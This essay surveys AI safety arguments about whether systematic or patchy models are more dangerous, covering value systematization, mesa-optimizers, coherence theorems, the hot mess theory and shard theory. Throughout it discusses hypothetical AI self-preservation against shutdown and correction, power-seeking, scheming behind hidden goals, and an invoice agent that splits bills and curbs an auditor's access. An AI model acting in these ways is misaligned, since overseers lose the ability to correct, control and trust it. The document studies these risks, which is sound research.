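The agent that wanted a short queue of unpaid invoices did its damage because it was good at its job and wanted one thing. People who fear systematic models expect more capable AI to go wrong in the same way, with more at stake than a ledger. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards models for doing well on cases they have not seen, which favours simple, broad rules over collections of narrow ones.
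2. The same pressure may act on a model's values and replace many narrow ones with a few broad ones.
3. A broad value applies in situations that training never covered, including some in which the model could take power.
4. A model that pursues a broad value consistently has reason to gather resources and to resist anyone who tries to change or stop it.

A model that went through all four steps might be very good to have if it held the values its developers intended, but with a misaligned goal it would use all its skill against the developers.

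### From simple rules to simple values

The clock-arithmetic network shows that training can replace many narrow answers with one rule, but the preference for simplicity doesn't always have that result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes how this preference leads networks to build internal models of the world, which usually help with new cases, but also to rely on any feature that happens to accompany the right answer. A vision model may learn to recognise insects by the leaves behind them and then miss an insect on an unusual background. The language models that did arithmetic with bags of heuristics never switched to a proper algorithm. So the preference for simplicity does push networks towards general rules, but they don't always learn one, even in arithmetic, where a perfect rule exists.

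In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) extends the idea from rules to values. He starts with beliefs. Physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as examples of traits that help animals pass on their genes. In both cases, a simpler, broader idea absorbed older ones. Ngo thinks the same can happen to values, by which he means concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves, such as freedom or respect. He calls this process value systematization, or "grokking values" for short.

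Scientists trade simplicity against fit with the data, because a theory that simplifies too much makes false predictions. No data can show that a value is false, so an agent simplifying its values is restrained only by its attachment to the values and goals it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. How far an agent systematizes depends on how much weight it gives to simplicity relative to conservatism.

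His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and settles cases they left unclear. But utilitarians must also accept some conclusions most people find repugnant, so the theory appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Milder cases are common, as when someone's various objections to harming nature grow into an identity as an environmentalist. The change can also demote a value without removing it. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying when a lie would do more good.

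But people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food. Ngo therefore warns against generalizing from human morality, and thinks AI systems may systematize their values much less than people do.

### Why a model would simplify its values

Weight decay and similar penalties already push networks towards simplicity, and Ngo expects developers to add more such pressure because it helps models apply their skills to new tasks. A model's own reasoning could add to this pressure. If developers reward a model for stating its intentions accurately before it starts a task, it may come to favour intentions that are quick to state and easy to justify, and further training may then build those intentions into its weights. This complicates the case for systematic models, because Pres and colleagues hoped that training a model to describe its own behaviour accurately would help expose deception.

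Other features of training favour conservatism. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so its values should shift slowly by default. Developers also have reason to prevent sudden shifts, which would make a model unreliable. Ngo leaves open how much a simpler value would simplify the model as a whole. A utilitarian cares about only one thing but has to work out how every action affects it, which may require a more complex model than following a list of rules.

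Commenters on Ngo's essay asked why a mind would give up its values for simpler ones. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob may work to improve the national economy because that helps them both, and still care about the economy only for their sake. Ngo replied that older values often fail to give an answer. Some people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley onto one person instead of several, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks for the same purpose. They may also think that using a lever rather than bare hands makes no moral difference. Those judgements are hard to reconcile, and Ngo assumes that a highly capable mind would notice and correct the parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

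That explains why a mind would revise its values, but not why it would make them simpler. Another commenter observed that a person whose rules conflict can add an exception, so that one rule applies in some situations and the other applies elsewhere. Experts seem to learn this way, and a strong chess player's rules become more specific and gain exceptions with practice. An agent that revised its values like this would become less systematic with experience, and nothing in Ngo's essay rules that out. The move from simple rules to simple values is the least secure part of the argument, and Ngo agrees that value systematization is very speculative.

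### What a model might come to value

Ngo expects the first highly general AI systems to learn a mixture of values closely tied to what earned them reward. Users would generally approve of some of these values, such as honesty and obedience. They would approve of others only in certain contexts, such as curiosity or a desire for more tools. Training might also instil a few values that people dislike but reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving it.

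A model like this would be fairly safe at first. Seizing power would conflict with many of its values, so its bad values would mostly show up in low-stakes matters. The patchiness of its aims would protect people. Ngo fears that systematization would remove that protection, and he sketches six ways this could happen.

| Earlier values | Broader value that might absorb them |
|---|---|
| Emotional connection with people, or appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over humans |
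| Curiosity, access to more tools, or stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality and coordination with other AI systems | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience and human morality | Doing what the human would have wanted in some idealized setting |
| Obedience and appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
| Getting high reward | Maximizing a certain type of molecular squiggle |

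Ngo counts two of these outcomes as helpful, presumably the two that draw on human morality. Obedience appears in two rows with very different results, so developers who taught a model to obey would still not know what its obedience would turn into. Even curiosity, which seems harmless in a research assistant, could become part of a desire for power.

Getting high reward is a simple goal during training, but it has no clear meaning after rewards stop. Ngo therefore expects that a model that kept systematizing its values would shift from pursuing reward to pursuing outcomes in the world. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task leads to broader misbehaviour, is a different process from a model reorganising values it already has.

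Testing might not reveal the change. A model that used to value honesty for its own sake could start telling the truth because it was useful, and its behaviour, and even its internal representation of honest behaviour, might differ little. The change might also come late, when the model encounters something new. Ngo compares this to a politician who sincerely promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

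### What might hold systematization back

An old thought experiment describes the extreme case, an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with some tiny molecular shape. Ngo gives two reasons to doubt that systematization would go so far. First, such a goal would look alien to the model's earlier self, so a model with anything like human conservatism would hesitate to adopt it. He expects early systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains face much tighter limits on size and data and so have more need to simplify. Second, simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already has. An agent that thinks about people, companies and countries as well as molecules can represent a value such as "maximizing power" quite simply, and "maximizing human flourishing" might not be much more complicated.

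Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which an agent's values become narrower. Suppose a model has learned to value acquiring resources, and developers then train it further on tasks where money is the only resource. Valuing money now earns as much reward as valuing resources in general. If the narrower value is also simpler, the broader one may fade. Similarly, people who set out to do good in general can come to care mostly about one cause.

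Concretization could work against deception. A model might behave well only because good behaviour will later help it achieve a hidden goal. If that goal rarely affects its behaviour, the network might be simpler without it, and training might leave a model whose goal is simply to behave well. But the process can also remove a value that people need the model to keep. Ngo imagines a model with several values, all but one of which merge into a single broad value. The other value then accounts for a large share of the remaining complexity, which makes it the obvious candidate for removal. If that value were respect for human instructions, removing it would make the model both simpler and more dangerous.

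### Models that search for ways to reach a goal

A broad value does little harm in a model that cannot plan. In 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* when training would produce a model that can plan. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. If it finds a network that is also an optimizer, the two may have different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

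Training might select such a network because searching is useful. No program can store a good response to every chess position, but a fairly short one can look ahead from any position and compare the results. In a varied enough task, a general procedure for finding good actions may beat a long list of habits, as the rotation method eventually beat memorised sums. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Plants mostly carry out heuristics that evolution selected, but humans also search for ways to get what they want. This search led them to build computers, and it also lets them decide to have no children, even though evolution selected for passing on genes. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

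In their example of a mismatch, developers reward an agent for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that has learned to seek doors and one that has learned to seek red things behave identically there. The agent is then placed in new mazes with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors. If it learned to seek red things, it navigates each maze successfully but goes to the wrong place. A less systematic agent that had memorised turnings would be more likely to get lost. The core of the case against systematic models is that the skill they carry over to new situations also lets them pursue a mistaken goal there.

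Even so, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions that lead training to find optimizers are very poorly understood. They also assumed that a model that searches will have a coherent objective, but noted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. A model might plan systematically and expertly for any task it is given, yet pursue different goals from one day to the next.

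### Models that ask what their goals are

Seth Herd thinks a model's own reasoning could turn inconsistent goals into consistent ones. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd (2025) imagines a successor to today's language models that handles long tasks, remembers its conclusions, and is helpful and honest with no hidden agenda. Asked to evaluate a product, it sorts reviews into real and fake. When it finishes, it asks why it was sorting them and remembers that it was trying to compare the product with others, then asks why it was doing that and remembers that a user told it to. Usually the model would stop there and deliver its results, but Herd sees no reason to assume that it always will. Developers train such models to work out what a goal is for, and the same habit could lead one to ask why it follows users at all.

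The model would not find a clear answer about its goals, because nobody wrote one down. Its goals are implicit in its weights, and several descriptions might fit its past behaviour. It could conclude that its purpose is to follow instructions, that harmlessness matters most and requires forcing people to be safe, or that helpfulness means acting on any earlier text in its input, whoever wrote it. To choose between these readings, it might consider what each would imply if it ran the world, a situation far from anything in its training. Once it noticed that its goals compete for time and resources, it would have a reason to decide which mattered most and to stop its future self from changing them.

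Herd thinks training on long tasks could both discourage and encourage goal changes. A model that changes its goal halfway through a task fails and earns less reward, but one that thinks hard about what a goal means often does better. The pressure against changing goals also fades as soon as the model stops changing them in training, so training applies only about as much pressure as the training tasks require. If a model has lasting memory, reaching a bad conclusion once might be enough, because the model could remember it.

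Herd also gives reasons for hope. A well-behaved model will tend to choose decent goals, and it might decide that it has no deeper goals to discover. Developers can also monitor its reasoning, as long as what it writes reflects how it thinks. When Herd led Claude Opus 4.1 through a long discussion of its goals, the model raised, with little prompting, the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting them. He ran the conversation once and offers it as an illustration. His scenario rests on argument and anecdote, because as of September 2025 he had found no experiments that directly tested how long reasoning about its goals affects a model.

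### Why a broad goal is a reason to seek power

An agent can seek power just because power helps it achieve another goal. The invoice agent, whose goal is a short queue, could clear more invoices with a higher payment limit or a second agent to help. If an auditor switched it off for a week, the queue would grow. If the firm gave it a different goal, it would stop trying to keep the queue short, which would be even worse by the standard of its original goal. Similar reasoning applies to almost any goal, so agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

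Maier and colleagues describe how training itself could encourage models to resist control. Strong optimization favours behaviour that keeps more routes to a high score open, such as staying in operation and becoming more capable. Controls on a model close off some of those routes, so optimization tends to favour resisting the controls. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimize general-purpose systems, but acknowledge that some researchers dispute whether instrumental convergence is inevitable.

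How much reason an agent has to seek resources and control depends on its goal. An agent that wants one particular invoice paid by noon has little use for a bigger budget, and taking over the accounts department would only delay it. An agent that wants to keep the queue short for ever has far more to gain from either. Broad values become dangerous when they have no natural stopping point, because an agent can always use more resources to pursue them.

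Gathering power takes effort now and brings benefits later, so it suits an agent that will still want the same thing when the benefits arrive. If an agent hoards money on Monday and by Thursday wants something money can't help with, the hoarding was a waste. Someone who fears power-seeking therefore needs a reason to expect capable agents to be consistent, and for many years the usual reason was that inconsistent agents lose resources.

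### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. It starts with A.

1. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar. The agent prefers C to A, so it pays.
2. The trader offers B in exchange for C and a dollar. The agent prefers B to C, so it pays.
3. The trader offers A in exchange for B and a dollar. The agent prefers A to B, so it pays.

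The agent has A again and is three dollars poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money. Economists call this a money pump and call the agent's strategy dominated, meaning that an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Here the alternative was to refuse every trade.

The coherence argument generalizes from such cases. Its first premise is that mathematical theorems show that any agent risks pursuing dominated strategies unless it acts as though it maximizes expected utility. Maximizing expected utility means giving each outcome a number, multiplying that number by the outcome's probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. The second premise is that highly capable agents will avoid dominated strategies. If both premises are true, highly capable agents will behave like maximizers of expected utility, and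 many people add that such maximizers are dangerous.

Rohin Shah accepted much of this but denied that it leads to danger. His *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) showed that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Suppose U(h, a) is 1 if the agent would take action a after history h (everything that has happened so far), and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the highest possible score whatever it does. A robot that twitches on the floor maximizes a function like this, and so does the agent that paid three dollars to go round in a circle, if it wanted that exact series of trades. So we can't infer that an agent will gather resources or resist being switched off just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. Shah was arguing against the claim that intelligence alone makes an agent goal-directed. He treated whether people will deliberately build goal-directed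 agents as a separate question.

Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on what it actually wants, not only on what an observer could suppose it wants. She imagines an assistant that signs its user up to a gym for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes $1 off for agreeing to go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. If the assistant wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say it simply wanted those three deals. Grace expects agents that fix such conflicts to become less wasteful versions of themselves, and hardly ever to become agents that want to twitch in a particular pattern. Less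 wasteful agents pursue their goals more effectively, so the pressure towards coherence is probably also a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap example supports Grace on this point. They note that a bottle cap trivially maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, so they define an optimizer by what happens inside it. Grace qualifies her reply by noting that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It also may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

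### An egg, an album and a pizza

Elliott Thornley went after the first premise. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the theorems that people usually cite and found none that supports it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent acts as an expected-utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them;
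- transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z;
- independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of Z;
- continuity: if it ranks Y between X and Z, some gamble on X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Connecting the two requires showing that an agent that violates one of the theorem's conditions will pursue a dominated strategy, and Thornley thinks this can't be shown for completeness. Suppose a person can have either a Fabergé egg or a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. Many people would still have no preference, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

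A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg and a dollar, then offering the egg back without the dollar. A person with no preference at either step might accept both trades and end up a dollar worse off. They can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Thornley argues that, for an agent whose strict preferences are transitive and who can foresee the trades on offer, this policy blocks every money pump against incomplete preferences and never requires a choice the agent dislikes. Such an agent avoids dominated strategies without being an expected-utility maximizer.

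Several readers objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One said his title was like denying that impossibility theorems about voting exist because their assumptions don't always hold, and challenged him to describe a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley answered that the premise is false regardless of what the theorems are called. He seems right about that, and anyone who relies on the theorems now has to argue for completeness separately.

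*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives an example in which two friends, John and David, share a pizza. They may swap it for others that come along, but either can veto a swap. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Because they disagree about anchovy, the pair has a preference gap between it and each of the others. If they hold a mushroom pizza, John blocks a swap to anchovy, and if they hold anchovy, David blocks a swap to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom if the only way to reach pepperoni is through anchovy, although both would rather have pepperoni.

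John and David can do better by signing a contract in advance. With some probability John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and with another David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If they choose the two probabilities correctly, they get anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Both gain, and the contract closes the gap in their combined preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences.

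This shifts the argument from avoiding losses to making gains. Thornley's policy keeps an agent from ending up worse off than it needed to be, but the agent may still miss an improvement that a contract would have secured. Wentworth and Lorell present their reasoning as a sketch. It assumes both friends expect the same offers, and that they plan ahead when they sign but not when they trade. An agent must also be able to bind its future choices, which developers might prevent. If the sketch is right, it is a problem for Thornley's proposal to make agents accept shutdown by giving them incomplete preferences.

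Training may matter more than either theorem or contract. A developer who scores an agent on its results, such as the money left at the end of a task, will mark down an agent that pays for a series of trades that leave it where it started, even if an observer could interpret those trades as something the agent prefers. The pressure towards consistency then comes from what developers reward, and it is strongest on the things that affect the score. Researchers would need to measure whether this pressure makes models' preferences more coherent as they become more capable. Grace suspects that competition similarly pushes agents to be consistent in valuing the resources they need to survive. A model could then remain inconsistent about most things but come to pursue money and computing power consistently, which would worry people most.

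## The case that patchy, heuristic-driven models are less dangerous

The fear of systematic models assumes that capable models will become consistent, which some researchers doubt. They think a model that relies on thousands of local heuristics is unlikely to take over anything. They often conflate a claim about the model's skills with a claim about its motives, though the two need different evidence.

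A model with patchy skills is less dangerous because it cannot carry out a long plan, whatever its motives. At the pump firm, such an agent might put a short queue above everything else and still give itself away by splitting a large bill into parts that don't add up. Patchy motives also make a model less dangerous, however capable it is, because its drives do not all push the same way. That agent might split bills flawlessly, but only on some days, because on others it prioritizes sending the manager a tidy report.

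### The hot mess theory

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google, pointed out that the usual story of a misaligned superintelligence assumes the machine will pursue its goal more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this because people seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they want conflicting things, change their minds and sabotage themselves. When the language models of the time misbehaved, they were almost never pursuing some other clear goal. Their behavior was ill-conceived, and a small change in wording could alter it. He proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

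To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, who had all done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most commonly, both. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a later study he co-wrote, restates the design. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the participants knew the hypothesis. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

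Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, probably because the coherence question combined several ideas. Raters had to judge how well an observer could explain an entity's behaviour as optimizing a single fixed utility function, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A woman who runs a bakery, raises two children and sings in a choir has no single aim, so she would score low on the first criterion, but she would score high on the last if her pursuits rarely conflict.

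People also overrate the coherence of simple things. An oak tree seems coherent because a short description covers nearly everything it does, but an oak that needed water would never learn to pull a lever to release it. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only look less so because people understand fewer of their actions. A list of familiar institutions will also leave out most of those that are both stupid and disorganised, because they rarely become well known. That alone could make intelligence and coherence look opposed.

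The survey records what eleven people associated with two loosely defined words, and the machines it lists are now several generations old. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique from 2026, dismisses the survey's notion of coherence as unrelated to an agent's ability to harm others. That seems broadly right, although the survey does make it harder to assume that intelligence brings consistency. Hägele and colleagues' experiments on language models measure error-incoherence, which is different from the survey's notion of coherence.

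### Why a random system would not pursue a goal

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect untidy behaviour. A dynamical system is anything that moves from one state to the next according to some rule. A language model is one, because its state is the text so far and each new word changes that state. An optimizer of a fixed goal is a very special case, because its steps have to lead towards the goal from whatever state it is in.

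A toy calculation shows how rare optimizers are among possible systems. Suppose a system's state consists of several quantities with ten possible values each, and that from every state the next step leads either nearer to the goal or further away. Two quantities give 100 states, and ten quantities give 10 billion. If a coin toss set the direction for each state, the chance that every step led nearer to the goal would be 1 in 2^100 for the small system and 1 in 2^10,000,000,000 for the large one. With infinitely many states, the chance is zero. Hägele and colleagues make roughly this point when they write that the optimizers of a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. They add that a model's space of states and actions grows as it gains abilities, which makes it harder for the model to act as an optimizer.

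According to the critique of their paper, nearly every interesting property has measure zero. A system chosen at random would not write grammatical English or do arithmetic either, but language models do both because training is a directed search. One of the researchers accepted this and replied that it was the point, since developers have to work hard for each such property. The argument then supports only the modest conclusion that we should not expect intelligence to bring the pursuit of a fixed goal automatically. It does little to rebut someone who expects models to pursue fixed goals because AI companies are working hard to build models that stay on course through long tasks.

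### Habits that once earned reward

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory describes what training might produce if it does not produce optimizers of a fixed goal. In this theory, values are influences on decisions that particular situations activate, and reward strengthens whichever influences were active when it arrived. A model formed this way acts on habits of thought that worked in the past and has no final goal guiding its choices.

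Defenders of this view point to animals. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it produced mammals that fear, play, make friends and love, and that seem to value these things for their own sake. No known species simply maximizes its number of descendants. Defenders also argue from a thought experiment about a pill that would make you maximize one simple utility function. Most people would probably refuse it because they would lose much of what they care about, and an agent with many changeable values would have the same reason not to change itself in this way. Herd, by contrast, expected that a model reflecting on its goals might decide which mattered most and then protect them from change.

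The pill example may prove less than it seems to, because someone who refuses the pill could still build a machine that maximizes one thing, and so could a patchy model. Defenders reply that nobody knows how to design a capable maximizer, because people can only train systems and see what comes out. But a developer could put an existing model inside a loop that proposes plans, scores each against a fixed goal and carries out the best. The loop would be clumsy, and for most goals a very bad idea, but it could still be built. Shard theory is better at explaining what training does by default than at predicting what people or models will build on purpose.

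### A goal for every task

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* concedes more, since it expects AI models to have goals in an ordinary sense. It illustrates this sense with a rat that has learned to take three steps and press a lever when a note sounds. An experimenter then puts the rat six steps from the lever. If it takes three steps and paws the air, it has only a routine. If it walks all six and presses the lever, it helps to think of the rat as wanting something. Useful AI models have to be like the rat that reaches the lever, because users want them to get around obstacles.

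The essay questions whether a model that pursues some outcome in each task must also pursue a single outcome across all of them. It may not, just as every taxi ride has a destination but not all rides go to the same place. Yet two well-known stories of AI takeover require a preference that stays the same from task to task and extends beyond the end of each one.

In the deceptive alignment scenario, a model behaves well in training only to serve a hidden goal. The essay compares this schemer with a model that simply carries out requests helpfully and honestly. Both must understand the task and what the developers want. The schemer also needs a permanent goal, and it must work out that behaving well serves that goal and recognize when to stop. None of these extra requirements improves its training score, so training might not produce them, as Ngo also suggested.

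People who expect schemers often reply that a vast number of hidden goals would lead a model to behave well in training, while only one very specific goal amounts to caring about what humans value. The essay answers with a parody borrowed from Pope, in which an image generator could draw any of countless llamas in its early layers, erase it, and then draw what the user asked for. Nobody expects this, however many possible llamas there are, because nothing would cause the network to draw one.

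In the other story, a model comes to value reward itself and seizes control of its source. But reward is part of the training process. To keep seeking it after training, the model would have to decide what counts as reward in the wider world, perhaps a number stored in a certain data centre. It might just as easily fall back on whatever behaviour had worked before.

The essay also answers two arguments from the case against systematic models. Instrumental convergence gives an agent some reason to protect its goals, but that reason may not be enough. A person who likes money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people have other values that outweigh it. Ngo's value systematization favours sweeping goals only if they are simpler. A value such as accepting correction is awkward to express as an outcome, so a model that systematized its values might treat that one as basic and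 adjust the others to fit it.

A commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* raised a problem for this argument. If a model takes its goals from its context, a page of text with an unlucky typo may give one copy a terrible goal. That copy could break into other computers and feed the same page to more copies. This would require a very capable model and poor security, but it shows that developers would have to worry about the worst context any copy encounters, not only the usual ones.

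### How much patchy skills protect

Suppose a plan takes 1,000 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right will complete the plan about once in 23,000 attempts. This failure rate protects people whatever the model's goal is, even if nobody has thought of that goal. But a model that gets 99.9% of steps right will succeed more than one time in three. Real plans leave some room for recovery, so the change need not be so abrupt, but success still becomes more likely as the model makes fewer mistakes.

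Developers want that improvement because a model too erratic to carry out a long plot is also too erratic to do a long job. Several commenters on the hot mess paper made this point, and said companies are eager to do well on tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. A model with patchy skills might also be unable to run a company for a week but excellent at breaking into computers, and some harms take only a few steps. Erratic models can cause accidents too.

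*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* goes further and argues that skills and motives can't be separated. It observed that AI was bad at long projects, such as large feats of engineering, and also showed little sign of wanting anything, and it called these "two sides of the same coin". "Wanting" here means only steering towards an outcome, as a chess program does when it reaches checkmate however you move. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so on this view they should also have come to want things more.

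A reply to the same essay questions the inference. A system may be very good at finding the action that produces the most X, but if it works just as hard when somebody asks for the most Y, it has a general skill and no attachment to X. The essay seems right that a model has to steer towards a task's goal to finish it, but the reply seems right that the skill can carry over to the next task without that goal. Better skills would then reduce the protection that comes from patchy skills and leave open what motives the model has.

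### How much patchy motives protect

Many critics of the hot mess theory think it measures the wrong thing. They would measure how much influence a system has over the world, because too much influence in the wrong direction is dangerous however inconsistent the system's motives are. Humans are a hot mess, yet they decide what happens to gorillas. A commenter on the critique of the hot mess paper suggests that orcas on the verge of building a civilisation would be much better off with nematode worms as neighbours than with humans, even if the worms are more coherent.

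Sohl-Dickstein recognized that an agent can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. He suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently scores 9. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently scores 30, which makes it more than three times as effective despite being less coherent. Researchers would have to measure whether capability grows faster than coherence falls.

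Defenders of patchy motives can fairly answer that the purpose of the influence matters. Humans do most of their damage to gorillas as a side effect of wanting farmland and timber, and some humans spend their lives protecting gorillas. A creature with one fixed goal that gorillas obstructed would have no competing motive to protect them. But this answer depends on some of the motives being protective, which variety alone does not ensure.

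Imagine that the invoice agent has three drives: to keep the queue short, to please suppliers, and to avoid awkward questions from the auditor. These often conflict. Pleasing a supplier may mean paying a doubtful bill, which the auditor would ask about. Yet a higher payment limit would serve the first two drives, reducing the auditor's access would serve the third, and switching the agent off would hinder all three. Conflicting drives can therefore be served by the same means. Restraining the agent would take a fourth drive that opposed gaining power and resisting shutdown, such as a habit of deferring to the manager. Ngo expected early models to be fairly safe for a similar reason.

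So a narrower version of the claim about motives holds. Patchy motives protect people when enough of them oppose gaining power and those motives are active in situations where the model could gain it. We couldn't tell whether a model meets these conditions by counting its drives.

### Whether the tangle would last

Even if a model's tangled heuristics make it less dangerous, they might not last. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes a tangled mind as inefficient, error-prone and sometimes self-defeating, so untangling it would also make it more capable. This complicates the hope of making models safe by understanding them, because the same understanding would show developers where a model undermines its own work. The essay's guess is that the first large gains in capability would come before the first large gains in safety.

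One argument is that becoming more capable can compete with becoming more coherent. A person who spends their time reflecting on what they really want may become more coherent, but has less time to earn money, take courses and befriend powerful people, which would make them more capable. If AI models face the same trade-off, pressure to make them more capable need not make them more coherent. Others argue that long tasks require coherence, since thousands of steps have to serve one result.

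A model can be coherent within each task without being coherent across tasks, because finishing a task only requires its own steps to fit together. Training on long tasks should therefore make a model's skills coherent sooner than its motives. It is hard to say how much sooner, particularly for a model that keeps its memory and works on one project for months, because a task that long begins to resemble a lasting goal. Sohl-Dickstein proposed watching whether intelligence and coherence begin to rise together. If they did, he wrote, people should worry more about the frightening kind of misalignment.

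### Strange drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, are not reassured by the possibility that AIs will remain a patchwork of heuristics. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that AIs will have "weird, strange, alien preferences" and will destroy humanity because it is in the way, not because they hate people. Their supplement to the book, *Resources for Chapter 3*, defines an AI as wanting something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as things change. This definition does not require a single goal, so an AI could meet it while steering towards a hundred odd outcomes at once.

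On this view, the drives are dangerous because they are strange. If training leaves a model with drives that nobody chose, few of them are likely to require that people stay alive, and a sufficiently powerful model would pursue them anyway. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book for offering little empirical evidence, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes that alien drives have to be unsafe. People also have peculiar preferences and mostly manage to live together, but they are roughly equal in power and so have to take account of one another. A superhuman AI might not have to.

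Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of what shard theory claims about where a model's values come from. They disagree with the defenders of patchy models about whether such a model would still steer outcomes effectively, and whether any of its drives would restrain it. They would probably consider the invoice agent with three drives no safer than the one that only wanted a short queue, because an auditor who found out about the queue would still have two drives to discover.

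## The case that safety depends on which part of a model is systematic

The auditor could accept an invoice agent without fully knowing its goals, as long as it reliably refused to split bills, alter the ledger or block its own off switch. Some researchers therefore want models to be systematic in certain respects and deliberately not in others. A model might reject harmful actions by a general rule without having any general goal. It might reason consistently about the world without having goals for it, or work competently at every task but have no preference about when people shut it down. The aim is to keep the predictability of a systematic model without the risk that it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

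### Matching the demand to the purpose

Queloz argues that how systematic a model needs to be depends on its purpose and its users. A network that detects breast cancer has a different role from one that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, and a defendant and a judge need different things from that prediction.

A model's purpose also determines which qualities matter. Consistently applied principles matter most for a model that has to make fair decisions, coherence for one that helps people understand a subject, and a small number of principles for one that teaches. A companion chatbot mainly has to avoid contradicting itself. Even people who use a model to criticise their own beliefs don't need it to derive everything from a few axioms, because they can also revise a principle that conflicts with a judgement they trust.

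Queloz writes about the answers models give people, but his approach carries over fairly naturally to safety. People who oversee a model need to predict what it will refuse to do, so they need it to apply its principles consistently. They have much less need for all its actions to serve one goal.

### Rejecting actions instead of sharing goals

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) finds it plausible that current training gives models strange motives, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict. He also grants that if a superhuman AI optimized the world as hard as it could for long-term goals that were slightly wrong, people would find the result almost worthless. But he thinks developers should aim for models that follow instructions and don't go rogue, such as by resisting shutdown or taking over the world, rather than try to build an AI they could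 trust with that much power.

This requires the model to reject rogue actions in themselves, whatever they would lead to. Carlsmith compares such a model to a person who refuses to lie. She checks whether what she is about to say is a lie, and if it is, she doesn't say it, even if refusing will predictably lead her to tell five lies later. Similarly, the model should follow its instructions now even if people will then shut it down and it will never follow another. A model that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist the shutdown.

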